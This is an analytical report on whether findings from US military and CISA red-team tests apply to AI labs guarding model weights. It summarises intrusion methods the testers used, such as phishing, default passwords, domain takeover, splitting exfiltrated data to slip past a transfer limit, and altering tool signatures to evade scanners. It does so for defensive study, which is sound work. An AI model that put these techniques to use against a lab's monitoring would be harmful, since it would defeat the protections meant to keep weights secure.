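# Do the lessons of military and federal cyber testing apply to frontier AI developers?

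## What government cyber tests measure and what an AI lab has to protect

The United States government pays teams of testers to break into its own computer networks and weapon systems. The main military programme dates from fiscal year 2003, and the government publishes some of the findings. Together with the published results of tests on civilian agencies, they form an unusually long public record of how well large, well-funded organisations resist skilled attackers.

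Frontier AI developers (AI labs), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Skilled attackers have reasons to attack them too, and much less is publicly known about how well they would withstand an attack. The government's record could fill some of that gap, but only where its lessons apply to a lab. Some lessons concern equipment that no lab owns, such as the data buses inside a military aircraft. Others concern weak passwords, neglected machines and slow repairs, which are found in large organisations of every kind.

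### Who tests whom

A red team is a group of testers who attack an organisation, with its leaders' permission, as a real adversary would. They usually don't warn the defenders, so the attack tests them as well as the machines.

In a cooperative vulnerability assessment, testers work with the system's owners, who give them documents and access, to list as many weaknesses as possible. In an adversarial assessment, a red team pursues a goal, such as disrupting an operation, using whichever weaknesses help it get there while defenders try to stop it. Military programmes often go through both. The Air Force finished two adversarial assessments of its KC-46A tanker aircraft in December 2024, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the evaluation of its new MH-139A helicopter will draw on both kinds of test. The list of weaknesses from a cooperative assessment doesn't show whether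 anyone would notice an intruder, while an adversarial assessment can miss weaknesses because a red team that gets in by one route often doesn't try the others.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's test office. It is independent, has its own statute, and reports to Congress every year. It oversees the testing of new weapons, though the armed services' own test agencies carry out most of the tests. It also manages the Cyber Assessment Program, in which red teams attack military commands, mostly during major exercises. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the programme covered four armed services and nine combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport) in fiscal year 2023. Some of its red teams also work between exercises. They stay on a network for longer than the usual week or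 two, look for subtler weaknesses, and then hand their access to the team that plays the enemy in the exercise.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does comparable work on the civilian side. Its red teams test federal civilian agencies and, on request, private infrastructure operators such as power or water companies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examines the test results and checks what the agencies did about them.

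The Pentagon's test office puts much of the detail in classified reports, one for each command and service it assesses. Its public chapter for 2023 uses "most" or "several" where a researcher would want a count. Readers can usually learn what kind of thing went wrong, but it is harder to learn how often it happened, and the explanation of the cause is sometimes only a phrase.

### Why a copy of the weights is enough

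An AI lab's most valuable possession is probably its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Much of the vocabulary for discussing their protection comes from the research organisation RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why a thief would want them. Training a model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, but a thief who copies the weights pays only to run it. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. It estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

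A stolen copy of the weights performs exactly as the original does, because weights are only numbers. To run it, the thief needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and considered it harder to keep secret than the weights.

A lab whose model weights are stolen also loses other defences. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Nevo, lead author of the RAND study. He said that a lab can monitor what its customers ask a model to do, but not how a stolen copy is used on someone else's machines. A lab can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove those refusals with some further training. The theft may leave no obvious sign, because the lab keeps its own copy and can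 continue serving customers.

Labs have other secrets worth stealing, above all their knowledge of how to train better models. That knowledge is spread across source code, documents and the memories of staff, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some of it can escape in a brief conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they form a single digital object. For a frontier model, they run to terabytes, which makes exfiltration (moving stolen data out of a network) easier to spot or slow down. Concentrating on weights is still a simplification, because a lab that protected them perfectly could lose its lead if its researchers revealed its training methods in conversation.

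### Where a lab keeps its weights

A lab has to protect many copies of the same model. RAND listed five settings in which it has to do this: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service through which customers send requests, and installations where another organisation runs the model.

The weights move constantly within a data centre. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how training keeps them in fast memory that the AI chips read repeatedly. Inference, the work of answering requests, also loads them onto the chips. Training runs save frequent checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work, and each checkpoint normally contains a full set of the weights at that moment.

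The rest of what a lab has to protect is its researchers' tools. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists two kinds of research that, like training and inference, need direct access to the weights: fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model works inside. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected this to become less common. Labs do not publish inventories of where their weights are kept, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

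### The RAND security levels

RAND also proposed a five-level scale for protecting weights. RAND defines each level, from SL1 to SL5, by the attacker it is meant to stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; a log of who had access |
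| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
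| SL5 | The most capable states in the few operations to which they give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, or most of that attacker's operations, but says only that this "could plausibly be claimed" of a system at SL5. It also wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted a standard for SL5 on behalf of a task force that wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The middle of the scale is also in use, since the agenda that NIST (2026) published for a July workshop on data centre security lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 as well as one on SL5.

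These levels rest on expert judgement, drawn largely from interviews with 32 specialists. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the higher levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore best read as a rough gauge, and it does not specify which level a given lab needs. Strong security in one area also does not make up for weak security in another, since an attacker who cannot hack a server may be able to bribe the person who runs it.

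RAND's scale includes testing, starting with outside reviews and basic red-teaming at SL2. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and a mandate that covers insider threats. At SL4, the testers should have experience with intelligence agencies, and the lab should repeatedly try to exfiltrate its own weights, by both automated and manual means. RAND thus already assumes that something like the government's method works outside government.

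### When a finding carries over

Whether a particular result also holds for a lab is a separate matter, and a surface resemblance between two networks does not settle it. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What did the testers find?
2. What caused it?
3. Does the same cause exist at an AI lab?
4. Does anything at the lab block the effect, or make it stronger?

A finding from government cyber tests applies to an AI lab if its cause is also present there and nothing at the lab cancels the effect. It applies in part if the cause is present only in some labs or systems, or if something at the lab weakens the effect.

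In a hypothetical case, a red team enters a military network by guessing the password of an old server. The finding is the guessed password, but the cause might be that nobody keeps a complete list of machines, so this server was missed when the command tightened its password rules. A lab where research teams set up machines for experiments and then move on could easily have the same problem. The answer to the fourth question might still differ between labs. If the lab requires a physical security key for every login, a guessed password alone does not give access, and the finding does not apply. If the forgotten server holds an old model checkpoint, the effect is far worse than it was for the military. RAND includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data in its list of ways to steal weights.

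The same weak password could have a different cause. If the server belonged to a weapon system, a supplier might have fixed the password into its equipment twenty years ago in a way that nobody can alter. A young company with modern machines is unlikely to have that problem, so it would learn very little from the finding. The public reports rarely give causes, and where the testers published only the result, any claim about labs depends on a guess about the cause.

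There is some general reason to expect shared causes. After the SolarWinds break-in, an attack through a software supplier that reached both companies and government departments, DOT&E judged in its *Cyber Assessment Program* that the Pentagon's cyber problems increasingly mirror those of the commercial sector, because the Pentagon relies more and more on commercial products. This supports applying the Pentagon's lessons about flaws in the products themselves, but has less bearing on lessons about how people watch a network or how an organisation spends its money.

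Given those distinctions, the findings fall into four classes. Technical weaknesses are flaws in hardware, software or their settings. They arise from particular products and configurations, so their relevance to labs depends on whether labs use the same ones. An aircraft control system that radio signals can disrupt has no close equivalent in a lab's ordinary work, but an unpatched server has an obvious one.

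Defenders' performance covers whether the people guarding a network notice an intruder, how quickly they do, and whether they can get the intruder out. A common measure is dwell time, the time an intruder stays inside before the defenders detect or remove them. DOT&E's report that commands often guard the edge of a network better than its interior describes performance. At a lab, the causes to look for would be staffing, training and sensors.

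Institutional habits are the ways an organisation decides what to fund, what to repair and whom to inform. The Pentagon's test office has observed, for instance, that some local defenders had better training and more resources than others, and has said that commands should make sure their subordinate units are properly equipped. A company also has budgets and priorities, but it has no military chain of command.

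Limits of the testing itself keep testers from finding out what they set out to learn. Most exercises leave little time for a realistic attack. DOT&E has pointed out that five days are barely enough to confirm that troops are ready for their basic missions, even without a cyberattack. When testers find nothing in a short test, the defences may be good or the time may have been too short. A lab that hires a red team for a week has the same trouble interpreting the result.

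Five differences between labs and government networks bear on the third and fourth questions:

- Labs do much of their work in commercial clouds, on machines that another company owns, and limited access to such infrastructure has kept the Pentagon from assessing it independently, according to DOT&E.
- Labs are in private ownership, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that a private firm bears the rising cost of the strongest security while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society.
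- Military tests are largely about mission assurance, which means making sure that an organisation can still do its essential job while under attack, and a thief can copy a lab's weights without interrupting any job at all.
- A lab has one asset of very high value, so an attacker knows from the start what to look for.
- A lab's systems change quickly, and Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits capture a single moment, which is a poor fit for frequent model updates.

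## Red-team results from military commands and weapon systems

Two sets of military test results are public in some detail. One comes from the Cyber Assessment Program's tests of commands, and the other from tests of new weapon systems, several years of which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed in 2018. Commands are probably more similar to an AI lab because they increasingly rely on commercial products. The public results from the weapon tests are more specific and include times, counts and some explanation of what went wrong.

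### How the tests of commands work

In a major exercise, a command's staff practise running a war or a crisis while the red team attacks. Separate assessment teams plan the test and analyse the results. When an attack succeeds, a leader of the attacking side helps the exercise controllers work out how it would have affected the operation, and they write that into the scenario. In the smaller events that often come first, testers may talk leaders through their contingency plans, try out dangerous attacks on a separate practice network, or set off attacks so that defenders can tune their sensors.

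Persistent operations give red teams more time. DOT&E described one in fiscal year 2023 that lasted about six months and involved three red teams, which worked in several regions at once and chose targets using intelligence about real attackers. In fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E, red teams used their access to commands in one part of the world to attack activity in another. In fiscal 2021, however, DOT&E called the operations more "part-time" than persistent because there were too few people to plan and run them.

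Close-access teams test buildings. They try to get into secure facilities and find out whether being there helps an attacker get into the networks.

The test office's counts for three fiscal years give a sense of the scale. The US fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025.

| Kind of event | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments of mission effects during exercises | 13 | 15 | 16 |
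| Physical security assessments | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Persistent campaigns | 6 | No separate count (seven commands supported) | 6 |
| Cooperative and other network assessments, defender training, tabletop exercises | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| Other, mainly tests of offensive capabilities and special projects | 15 | 21 | 29 |
| Total | 49 | 50 | 72 |

The totals are easy to misread because only 22 of the 72 events in fiscal 2025 were exercise assessments or persistent campaigns, the two kinds in which red teams most clearly face defenders on a working network. The 12 cooperative events included "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders share information so that they can find a problem, fix it and check the fix together.

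### What happens once a red team is inside

In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that perimeter defences were effective at most of the commands and services it assessed, but that defences against an intruder who had already got through were often lacking. Red teams that got inside generally succeeded. DOT&E considered this serious because a persistent attacker will very probably get through any perimeter eventually. A year earlier, it had written that its red teams routinely got through. That is compatible with the 2023 finding of effective perimeters if a good perimeter stops many attempts but a patient team still finds a way in.

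Part of the cause seems to be that movement inside a network is hard to see. DOT&E analysed exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2020 and concluded that defenders have particular trouble detecting an intruder moving around in search of a target. An intruder who has stolen an employee's login can look much like that employee. The other part is how the networks are set up. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E still found shortfalls in multifactor authentication and in the control of powerful accounts. Commands also had difficulty dividing their networks into segments and limiting each user to the data they needed. Any organisation that has grown quickly and wants its staff to share data easily could have the same weaknesses.

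DOT&E also saw layered defences fail because local organisations depended on protections run by a higher level of the Pentagon and didn't know those protections had stopped working. A lab has fewer layers of command, but its research teams may depend in the same way on a central security team or a cloud supplier.

Weak internal defenses are common but not inevitable. In fiscal 2022 at least two commands had hardened their headquarters networks so well that red teams could not get in or move around, even when DOT&E arranged access for them. The year before, DOT&E had similarly reported that red teams had difficulty degrading missions where well-trained people actively defended a network built on "zero trust", a design that assumes intruders are already inside and checks every request for data instead of trusting whoever is on the network. The networks that did well had both the design and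 the defenders, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. DOT&E had also recommended moving in this direction for years, so it was not a neutral judge. Its 2021 advice, though, was to concentrate on defenders more than on their tools.

Edwards (2019) reported in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* that red teams found it harder to breach networks in fiscal 2018. However, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) estimated that these gains were not outpacing the growing capabilities of potential attackers. Looking back over a decade, DOT&E found better defences against low- and mid-level threats but did not claim the same for the most advanced ones. The comparison between these defences and foreign attackers' capabilities rests largely on secret intelligence, so outsiders can't check it.

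DOT&E's general findings for fiscal 2025 are mostly about connections and communication. Links between systems and networks continued to magnify the risk from a local weakness. DOT&E's teams also often saw gaps in how commands combined intelligence about attackers and in how they reported and responded to incidents. Ships, for example, had problems reporting and classifying cyber incidents. The services' separate reporting lines probably make these communication gaps worse for the military than for a company with one security team. The risk from connections also applies outside the military, and is arguably greater at a lab where many teams can access the same storage.

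One of the year's assessments covered a situation unusually close to an AI lab's. Over several years, testers examined the Air Force's research and development work at one complex of sites. They looked at the risk before open conflict, when an enemy is more likely to gather information than disrupt operations. DOT&E reported that the testers found weaknesses that exposed data and worked with the Air Force on repairs. The public account does not give the number of weaknesses or the kind of data, so it shows little more than that a well-resourced research organisation had this problem.

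### From the building to the network

DOT&E reported that the nine close-access missions of fiscal 2025 found weaknesses at multiple facilities that made further attacks on the network possible. The techniques and the number of facilities that failed are not public. In general, someone who gets into a building can look for an unlocked computer or plug a small device into a network socket, and so bypass many defences against remote attackers.

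The likely cause is that organisations trust people and machines inside the organisation more than those outside it. The weapon tests that GAO reviewed are consistent with this. One system's defences kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders", a Pentagon term for people who can physically reach a system but are not authorised to use it, such as visitors touring a ship.

These results don't depend on the buildings being military. Bases have guards and controlled entrances, and many office buildings have less protection, so a lab has no obvious reason to expect a better result. If a lab keeps its model weights in a distant data centre, an intruder in its offices would have no direct physical access to them, but might still reach them through a researcher's unlocked workstation.

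### Weapon systems tested between 2012 and 2017

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviews reports of tests run on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. It also draws on interviews with test organisations and with officials from nine major programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws that an enemy could have used against their missions. GAO withheld the names of the systems and the number of reports it read.

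Testers often needed little time or skill to break in. Two testers got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another test, a team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined attacker can spend months or years on a target. That is a fair objection to comparing systems by how quickly testers broke in, but a password that can be guessed in nine seconds is still a weakness.

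Several teams got in through commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which they found on the internet. On another system, the designers had limited what each type of user could do but left internal messages unencrypted. An ordinary user could therefore read an administrator's username and password as they crossed the network and use them to log in.

Many of the results concern control or disruption. One team made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another copied 100 gigabytes of data, which is more relevant to an AI lab. A frontier model's weights take up far more space, but the testers still removed a large amount of data from a system that the military considered sensitive.

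Defenders often failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made itself easy to detect. In some tests the detection software worked, but people did not respond to it. On one system the warning light was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. On another, testers rebooted the system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Several systems logged the testers' activity, but nobody read the logs.

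These failures have different causes:

- **Default passwords and unread logs** seem to come from nobody having the job of checking. One system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs at all. This can happen anywhere.
- **Ignored alarms** come from too many false or trivial warnings. A company that collects security alerts from thousands of machines could easily have the same problem.
- **Insecure design** came largely from the Pentagon's own buying rules. Until around 2014 many programmes had no high-level cybersecurity requirement, and some tried to avoid cyber tests on the grounds that they had no such requirement to meet. The paperwork is peculiar to the military, though builders elsewhere also neglect what nobody asks them for.
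- **Slow patching** is partly peculiar to weapons. Officials from one programme were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but testing a fix fully could take months, because a faulty one might bring down an aircraft. A web service has much less excuse.

Overconfidence was another problem. Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber test. Officials at one agency cited a list of the controls they had installed as evidence. Others dismissed bad results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information than an attacker would have. The testers replied that a capable state has the time and money to gather such information. Their reply seems right for the strongest attackers, though less so for ordinary criminals. A company that can show certificates and policies but no test results would be in much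 the same position as the agency that listed its controls.

The Pentagon had begun to change its rules before GAO published its report. From 2014 it required operational tests to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats, and in 2015 it changed its main requirements policy to require that systems work in a degraded cyber environment. GAO thought it was too early to judge the effect because new requirements apply mostly to new programmes, which take years to reach testing.

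In fiscal 2021, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon was still deploying security tools, such as network monitors, without realistic testing and often without a dedicated office to manage them. It called this a root cause of many problems it found in the field, including insecure design and poorly trained defenders. The following year, DOT&E found that fairly simple attacks through radio signals could seriously disrupt missions. The radio attacks have little bearing on an AI lab, but a fast-growing lab could also buy a security product without giving anyone the time and training to run it.

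### Repairs and retests

Commands almost always do better when they are tested again. DOT&E attributed this to the recommendations that follow every assessment, and described well-defended parts of networks that had been through several rounds of testing and repair. In fiscal 2025, for example, Navy ships with an embedded cyber defence team and standard procedures reported more incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E also measured improvements in how Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, combined data from different sensors.

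This may be the most encouraging result in the military record, but it has no published figures and no comparison group of untested commands. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway as the Pentagon introduced new tools. Fixing the problems testers found last time also doesn't show that a command is safer against an attack they didn't try.

Weapon programmes sometimes did much worse. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws that an earlier assessment had identified, and the new test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials told GAO that they had worked out a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. In another test, the team exploited 10 flaws already on record from earlier assessments.

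The difference probably comes from who can make the repair and whether anyone checks it. Staff who run a command's network can change many settings themselves, and they know that a red team may return the following year. A weapon programme may have to wait for a contractor to alter the product. Most of this applies outside the military. An AI lab runs much of its own software and can often repair it quickly, but it may also have to wait for suppliers, and someone still needs to confirm that each repair was made.

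### What the results leave out

The commands are not a random sample, because Congress told the test office to test during major exercises. The results therefore depend on which exercises take place and which networks they include. There is less evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic because exercises were cancelled. In fiscal 2025 the programme did at least some work at every combatant command, but that does not mean it tested every important network. The weapon tests leave out systems that entered service before the Pentagon emphasised such testing, and some systems that officials feared a test would disrupt.

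Little of the evidence on weapons is public, as with the classified reports on commands. GAO was deliberately vague, and warned that its examples were unique to each system and that programmes might have fixed flaws found during development before the weapons entered service. The nine-second password and the one-day takeover therefore show only what can happen. The finding about nearly all major programmes is the only one that indicates how common serious flaws were.

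Exercise rules limit what red teams can do. DOT&E wrote in 2022 that most exercises put far less stress on defenders than an advanced attacker would, and seldom allowed realistic damage. Commanders don't want a cyberattack to ruin an exercise that also has to train troops in other skills. DOT&E had warned that these limits create a false sense of confidence. The commanders' reason is specific to the military, but a company might restrict its testers in a similar way to keep its public service running.

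Weapon testers worked under limits too. Most cyber assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and outside events cut one short, leaving the team 41 hours with the system. In at least one case, testers could not attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon relied on. GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total.

Most of these limits make defences look better than they are. Some test conditions make them look worse, such as giving the red team inside knowledge or access at the start. A red team's success under those conditions is weaker evidence about the perimeter, but still good evidence about the defences inside it.

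### Too few skilled attackers

The Pentagon's red teams are short of people and tools. Over the several years to fiscal 2023, they lost many of their experienced operators, and DOT&E expected recovery to take many years and much more money. Private employers were offering higher pay and, as DOT&E had noted the year before, remote work. The operators who stayed faced growing demand.

The shortage makes the tests easier for defenders. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* summary for fiscal 2019 described a widening gap between the test office's red teams and the attackers that foreign states employ. A later DOT&E comparison cited too little time on the network, limited tools, weaknesses in technique, unrealistic exercise rules and a lack of planning for a whole campaign. In fiscal 2023 the office supported work on altering the recognisable traces of red-team tools so that virus scanners would not catch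 them. An advanced attacker would probably avoid such easily recognised tools.

Secrecy also limits how fully test teams can imitate advanced attackers, because the government's best information about those attackers is often too highly classified for the teams to use. A private lab would probably have even less access to that information.

The office reporting these shortages has an interest in getting more resources, so its complaints deserve some caution. But the complaints have been consistent over several years, and they fit the failures to run persistent operations full time. The pay problem is largely a government one, since AI labs are among the private employers that can outbid the Pentagon. The labs still have to hire from the same limited pool of people who can imitate a state's best hackers.

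### The 2025 staff cuts

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff and drop work that was redundant or not required by law. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the order reduced authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth projected that the change would save $300 million a year and, according to Defense One (2025), said it would get weapons to troops faster.

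Reports differ on how many people worked there before the cuts. Defense One reported 94 employees, CBS News reported 118 civilians, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 positions, 106 of them filled. Some of the difference probably comes from counting positions in one case and people in another. All three agree that 30 civilian posts were to remain.

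Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter in June asking Hegseth whether the testing office would continue its cyber assessment programme, which tests commands. The programme continued, and its staffing recovered better than that of most of the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records that the programme's civilian positions fell from 10 in May 2025 to 5 in June, then rose to 9 by January 2026, when the whole office had 45. The 72 events of fiscal 2025 don't show that the cuts were harmless, because the order for them came almost eight months into that year.

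Oversight of weapon tests suffered more visibly. The office oversaw between 237 and 266 programmes a year from fiscal 2021 to 2024, but 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented flaws. The loss of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undocumented flaw as a result.

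The test office is independent by statute, but the head of the department it tests still removed most of its civilian posts with a memo. A lab's internal red team usually has no statutory protection, and its budget depends on the executives whose security it tests.

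## CISA's tests of civilian agencies and private infrastructure operators

The military record covers only networks and weapons that serve the Pentagon, so it can't show whether a failure has a military cause or one common to all large organisations. CISA uses similar methods to test federal agencies and infrastructure operators, and it has published detailed accounts of a few tests. These accounts are far fewer than the Pentagon's, but they include much that the military summaries leave out, such as timelines, counts and causes.

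A private infrastructure operator has to ask CISA for a test, but CISA can test a federal agency without warning it. In a standard test of an operator, only a few "trusted agents" inside the organisation work with the red team. The team first tries to get in, stay hidden and reach certain sensitive systems. It then deliberately stages a series of noticeable events, such as creating a new administrator account or running fake ransomware, to see who reacts. For federal agencies, CISA has a longer version called SILENTSHIELD, which measures how long an intruder could stay undetected and ends with months of work with the defenders.

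CISA does not name the organisations it writes about, so an infrastructure operator may be a company or a publicly owned utility. Strictly speaking, the comparison is therefore between federal agencies and organisations outside the federal government.

### A well-defended operator that noticed almost nothing

The earliest of three reports, CISA (2023), covers a three-month test in 2022 of a large operator with sites across the United States. The team found nothing it could easily exploit among more than three million of the operator's internet addresses, so it turned to phishing. It sent tailored emails to seven employees, corresponded with some of them, and got two to run a malicious file.

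Once inside, the team found ordinary user accounts with administrator rights on important servers. It phished one of those users and later took over the domain, the central directory that holds an organisation's accounts and controls where each one can log in. An intruder who controls the domain can impersonate almost any employee. The team then used the operator's own device-management software to take control of workstations connected to the two systems it was targeting. It reached neither system, because a multifactor authentication prompt blocked its attempt on one and time ran out before it could try its plan for the other.

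As far as the team could tell, the defenders noticed none of this. Ten of the 13 staged events also drew no reaction, including one in which the team sent 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. In response to the other three, defenders isolated a machine that was searching the directory in bulk, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four users reported the fake ransomware.

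CISA blamed too little monitoring, excessive rights for ordinary users and insecure default settings. At one site, nobody had changed the password of one of the domain's most important accounts for over a decade. CISA still called the operator's security mature, with some justification, since the operator tested itself regularly and the team could not crack the password of any of the 610 service accounts (accounts used by programs rather than people) it tried. An organisation can evidently be good at keeping attackers out but poor at noticing those who get in. DOT&E found the same at many military commands.

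### Five months inside a civilian agency

In July 2024 CISA published a report on its test of a large civilian agency. The test lasted about eight months in 2023. For the first five months, the team mainly imitated a foreign state's hackers, and for the last three it worked with the agency's staff.

The team got in by two routes. One was a publicly known flaw in a web server, which the agency had failed to patch for three months. After the team told its contacts about the flaw, the agency took more than two weeks to install the fix. The flaw gave the team access to a group of servers running Solaris, an operating system now found mostly in older installations, but not to the agency's Windows network. The team got into the Windows network by phishing an employee who dealt with the public.

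On the Windows side, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left in an open folder. It used two powerful service accounts whose passwords had stayed the same for over eight years. With that access, it took over the domain and reached some of the agency's most sensitive servers, none of which had noticeable extra protection. It also followed the agency's network connections to federal partner organisations and got onto a machine at one of them.

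After five months, the team told the agency's security operations centre, the staff who watch the network for attacks, that it was in the network. The centre did not appear to be investigating. The agency's security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, including the one from the first phishing email, but staff did not always check such alerts as part of their daily routine. Another of the team's tools malfunctioned and sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, which the agency's monitoring did not classify as unusual.

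System administrators noticed strange traffic and spent weeks investigating it, but the security operations centre did not know about their inquiry. The red team watched the administrators work and reinstalled its tools elsewhere.

CISA blamed weak internal barriers, poor logs, and a habit of looking for traces of known tools instead of suspicious behaviour. The defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways, so a new team with different methods got past nearly all their detection rules. A lab that hires the same testers every year could train its defenders in the same narrow way. The tested agency also kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so some records of a break-in could have expired before anyone looked for them.

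CISA partly blamed bureaucracy. Several IT teams shared responsibility for the monitoring tools, and the security operations centre could not quickly change its own detection rules. The defenders did not monitor one kind of internet traffic because they believed a parent body was monitoring it. DOT&E described the same false assumption in the military.

The agency improved during the joint work, removing over 30% of its service accounts and rebuilding whole clusters of servers. CISA withheld the details of its methods, so the agency had to develop its own detection rules, which uncovered some techniques it had not known about. This is somewhat better evidence of learning than the military retests provide, because a defender who had only fixed a list of known problems would not have found those techniques.

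### A flaw that managers had accepted

The third report, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024), covers a test of about three months that another infrastructure operator had requested. Phishing failed this time. One of 13 targets ran the malicious files, but a security product the team did not know about stopped them. The team then found an outdated service on a web server, along with a backdoor that an earlier outside tester had probably left.

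The operator's security team had warned managers about the outdated software, but the managers accepted the risk. Later, an outsider taking part in the operator's program for reporting security flaws broke in by exploiting that software. This persuaded management to support a fix. The security team put a filter in front of the server but set it to record attacks without blocking them, and they had no effective check that would have revealed the mistake.

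The team moved from the web server to shared storage that held the home folders of hundreds of users. It found 61 private keys there, which work much like passwords, and some of them gave it full control of hundreds of servers. About two weeks after getting in, it took over the Windows domain. It reached several sensitive systems but found no way to the devices that run the physical infrastructure.

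CISA's team thought the web server's flaw was too dangerous to leave open, so CISA formally reported it to the operator. The defenders started hunting only after that report. They did fairly well on the operator's Linux servers. A week later they declared an incident, and over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would only watch so the test could continue. The defenders caught very little in the Windows network, and the team went undetected for the whole test on some old machines without security software.

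A proxy server probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out 1 gigabyte of mock data. The team then split the data into 100-megabyte pieces and succeeded. The operator blocked the destination some hours later. A limit on the size of a single transfer is therefore weak protection for a large file, such as a set of model weights, unless someone also monitors the total amount sent.

CISA blamed the operator for relying too heavily on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that looks for malicious activity, without enough protection on the network between computers. It also said that staff had too little training and too few resources, and that managers had misjudged the risk. EDR did stop the phishing, but nobody read the alert it raised.

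### The three tests side by side

| | Multi-site operator (report of February 2023) | Civilian agency (July 2024) | Operator with the accepted flaw (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months | Eight months, including three of joint work | About three months |
| Way in | Phishing | Unpatched web server; phishing | Outdated web server with a leftover backdoor |
| How far the team got | Whole domain, but neither target system | Whole domain, sensitive servers and a partner organisation | Whole domain and some sensitive systems |
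| What defenders noticed | Almost nothing, even when the team was noisy | No effective response before CISA told them after five months | Much of the activity on Linux after CISA's warning, little on Windows |
| What CISA blamed | Thin monitoring, excessive rights, default settings | Weak barriers, poor logs, divided teams, searching only for known tools | Reliance on EDR, too little training, risk accepted by managers |

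The dwell times in these tests are minimums, because the multi-site operator's test ended before the defenders found the team, and CISA revealed itself to the agency. The agency's five months also don't show that it was worse at detecting intrusions than the multi-site operator, whose whole test lasted only three months.

The agency was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it had no notice of the test, while the operators had asked for theirs and may already have been more interested in security. Even so, the red team took over the whole domain at all three organizations.

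### Two tests at the same time in 2026

CISA published a closer comparison on 25 August 2026. Its red teams had attacked a government body and a water utility at the same time, with similar methods. Starks (2026) reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that such tests are voluntary and done on request, so differences in notice matter less here than in the earlier comparison.

At the government body, the team found a web application that still had its default login and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. It reached all the sensitive systems it had targeted, then read the security staff's email to check whether they had noticed, which they had not. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reported that thousands of false alarms, many rated more serious than the real alerts, hid the intrusion. When staff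 reviewed some of the real alerts, they couldn't work out who owned the system involved and marked the alerts as false. The organisation had several security operations centres with different products and no shared view, and its analysts had no written procedure for escalating problems.

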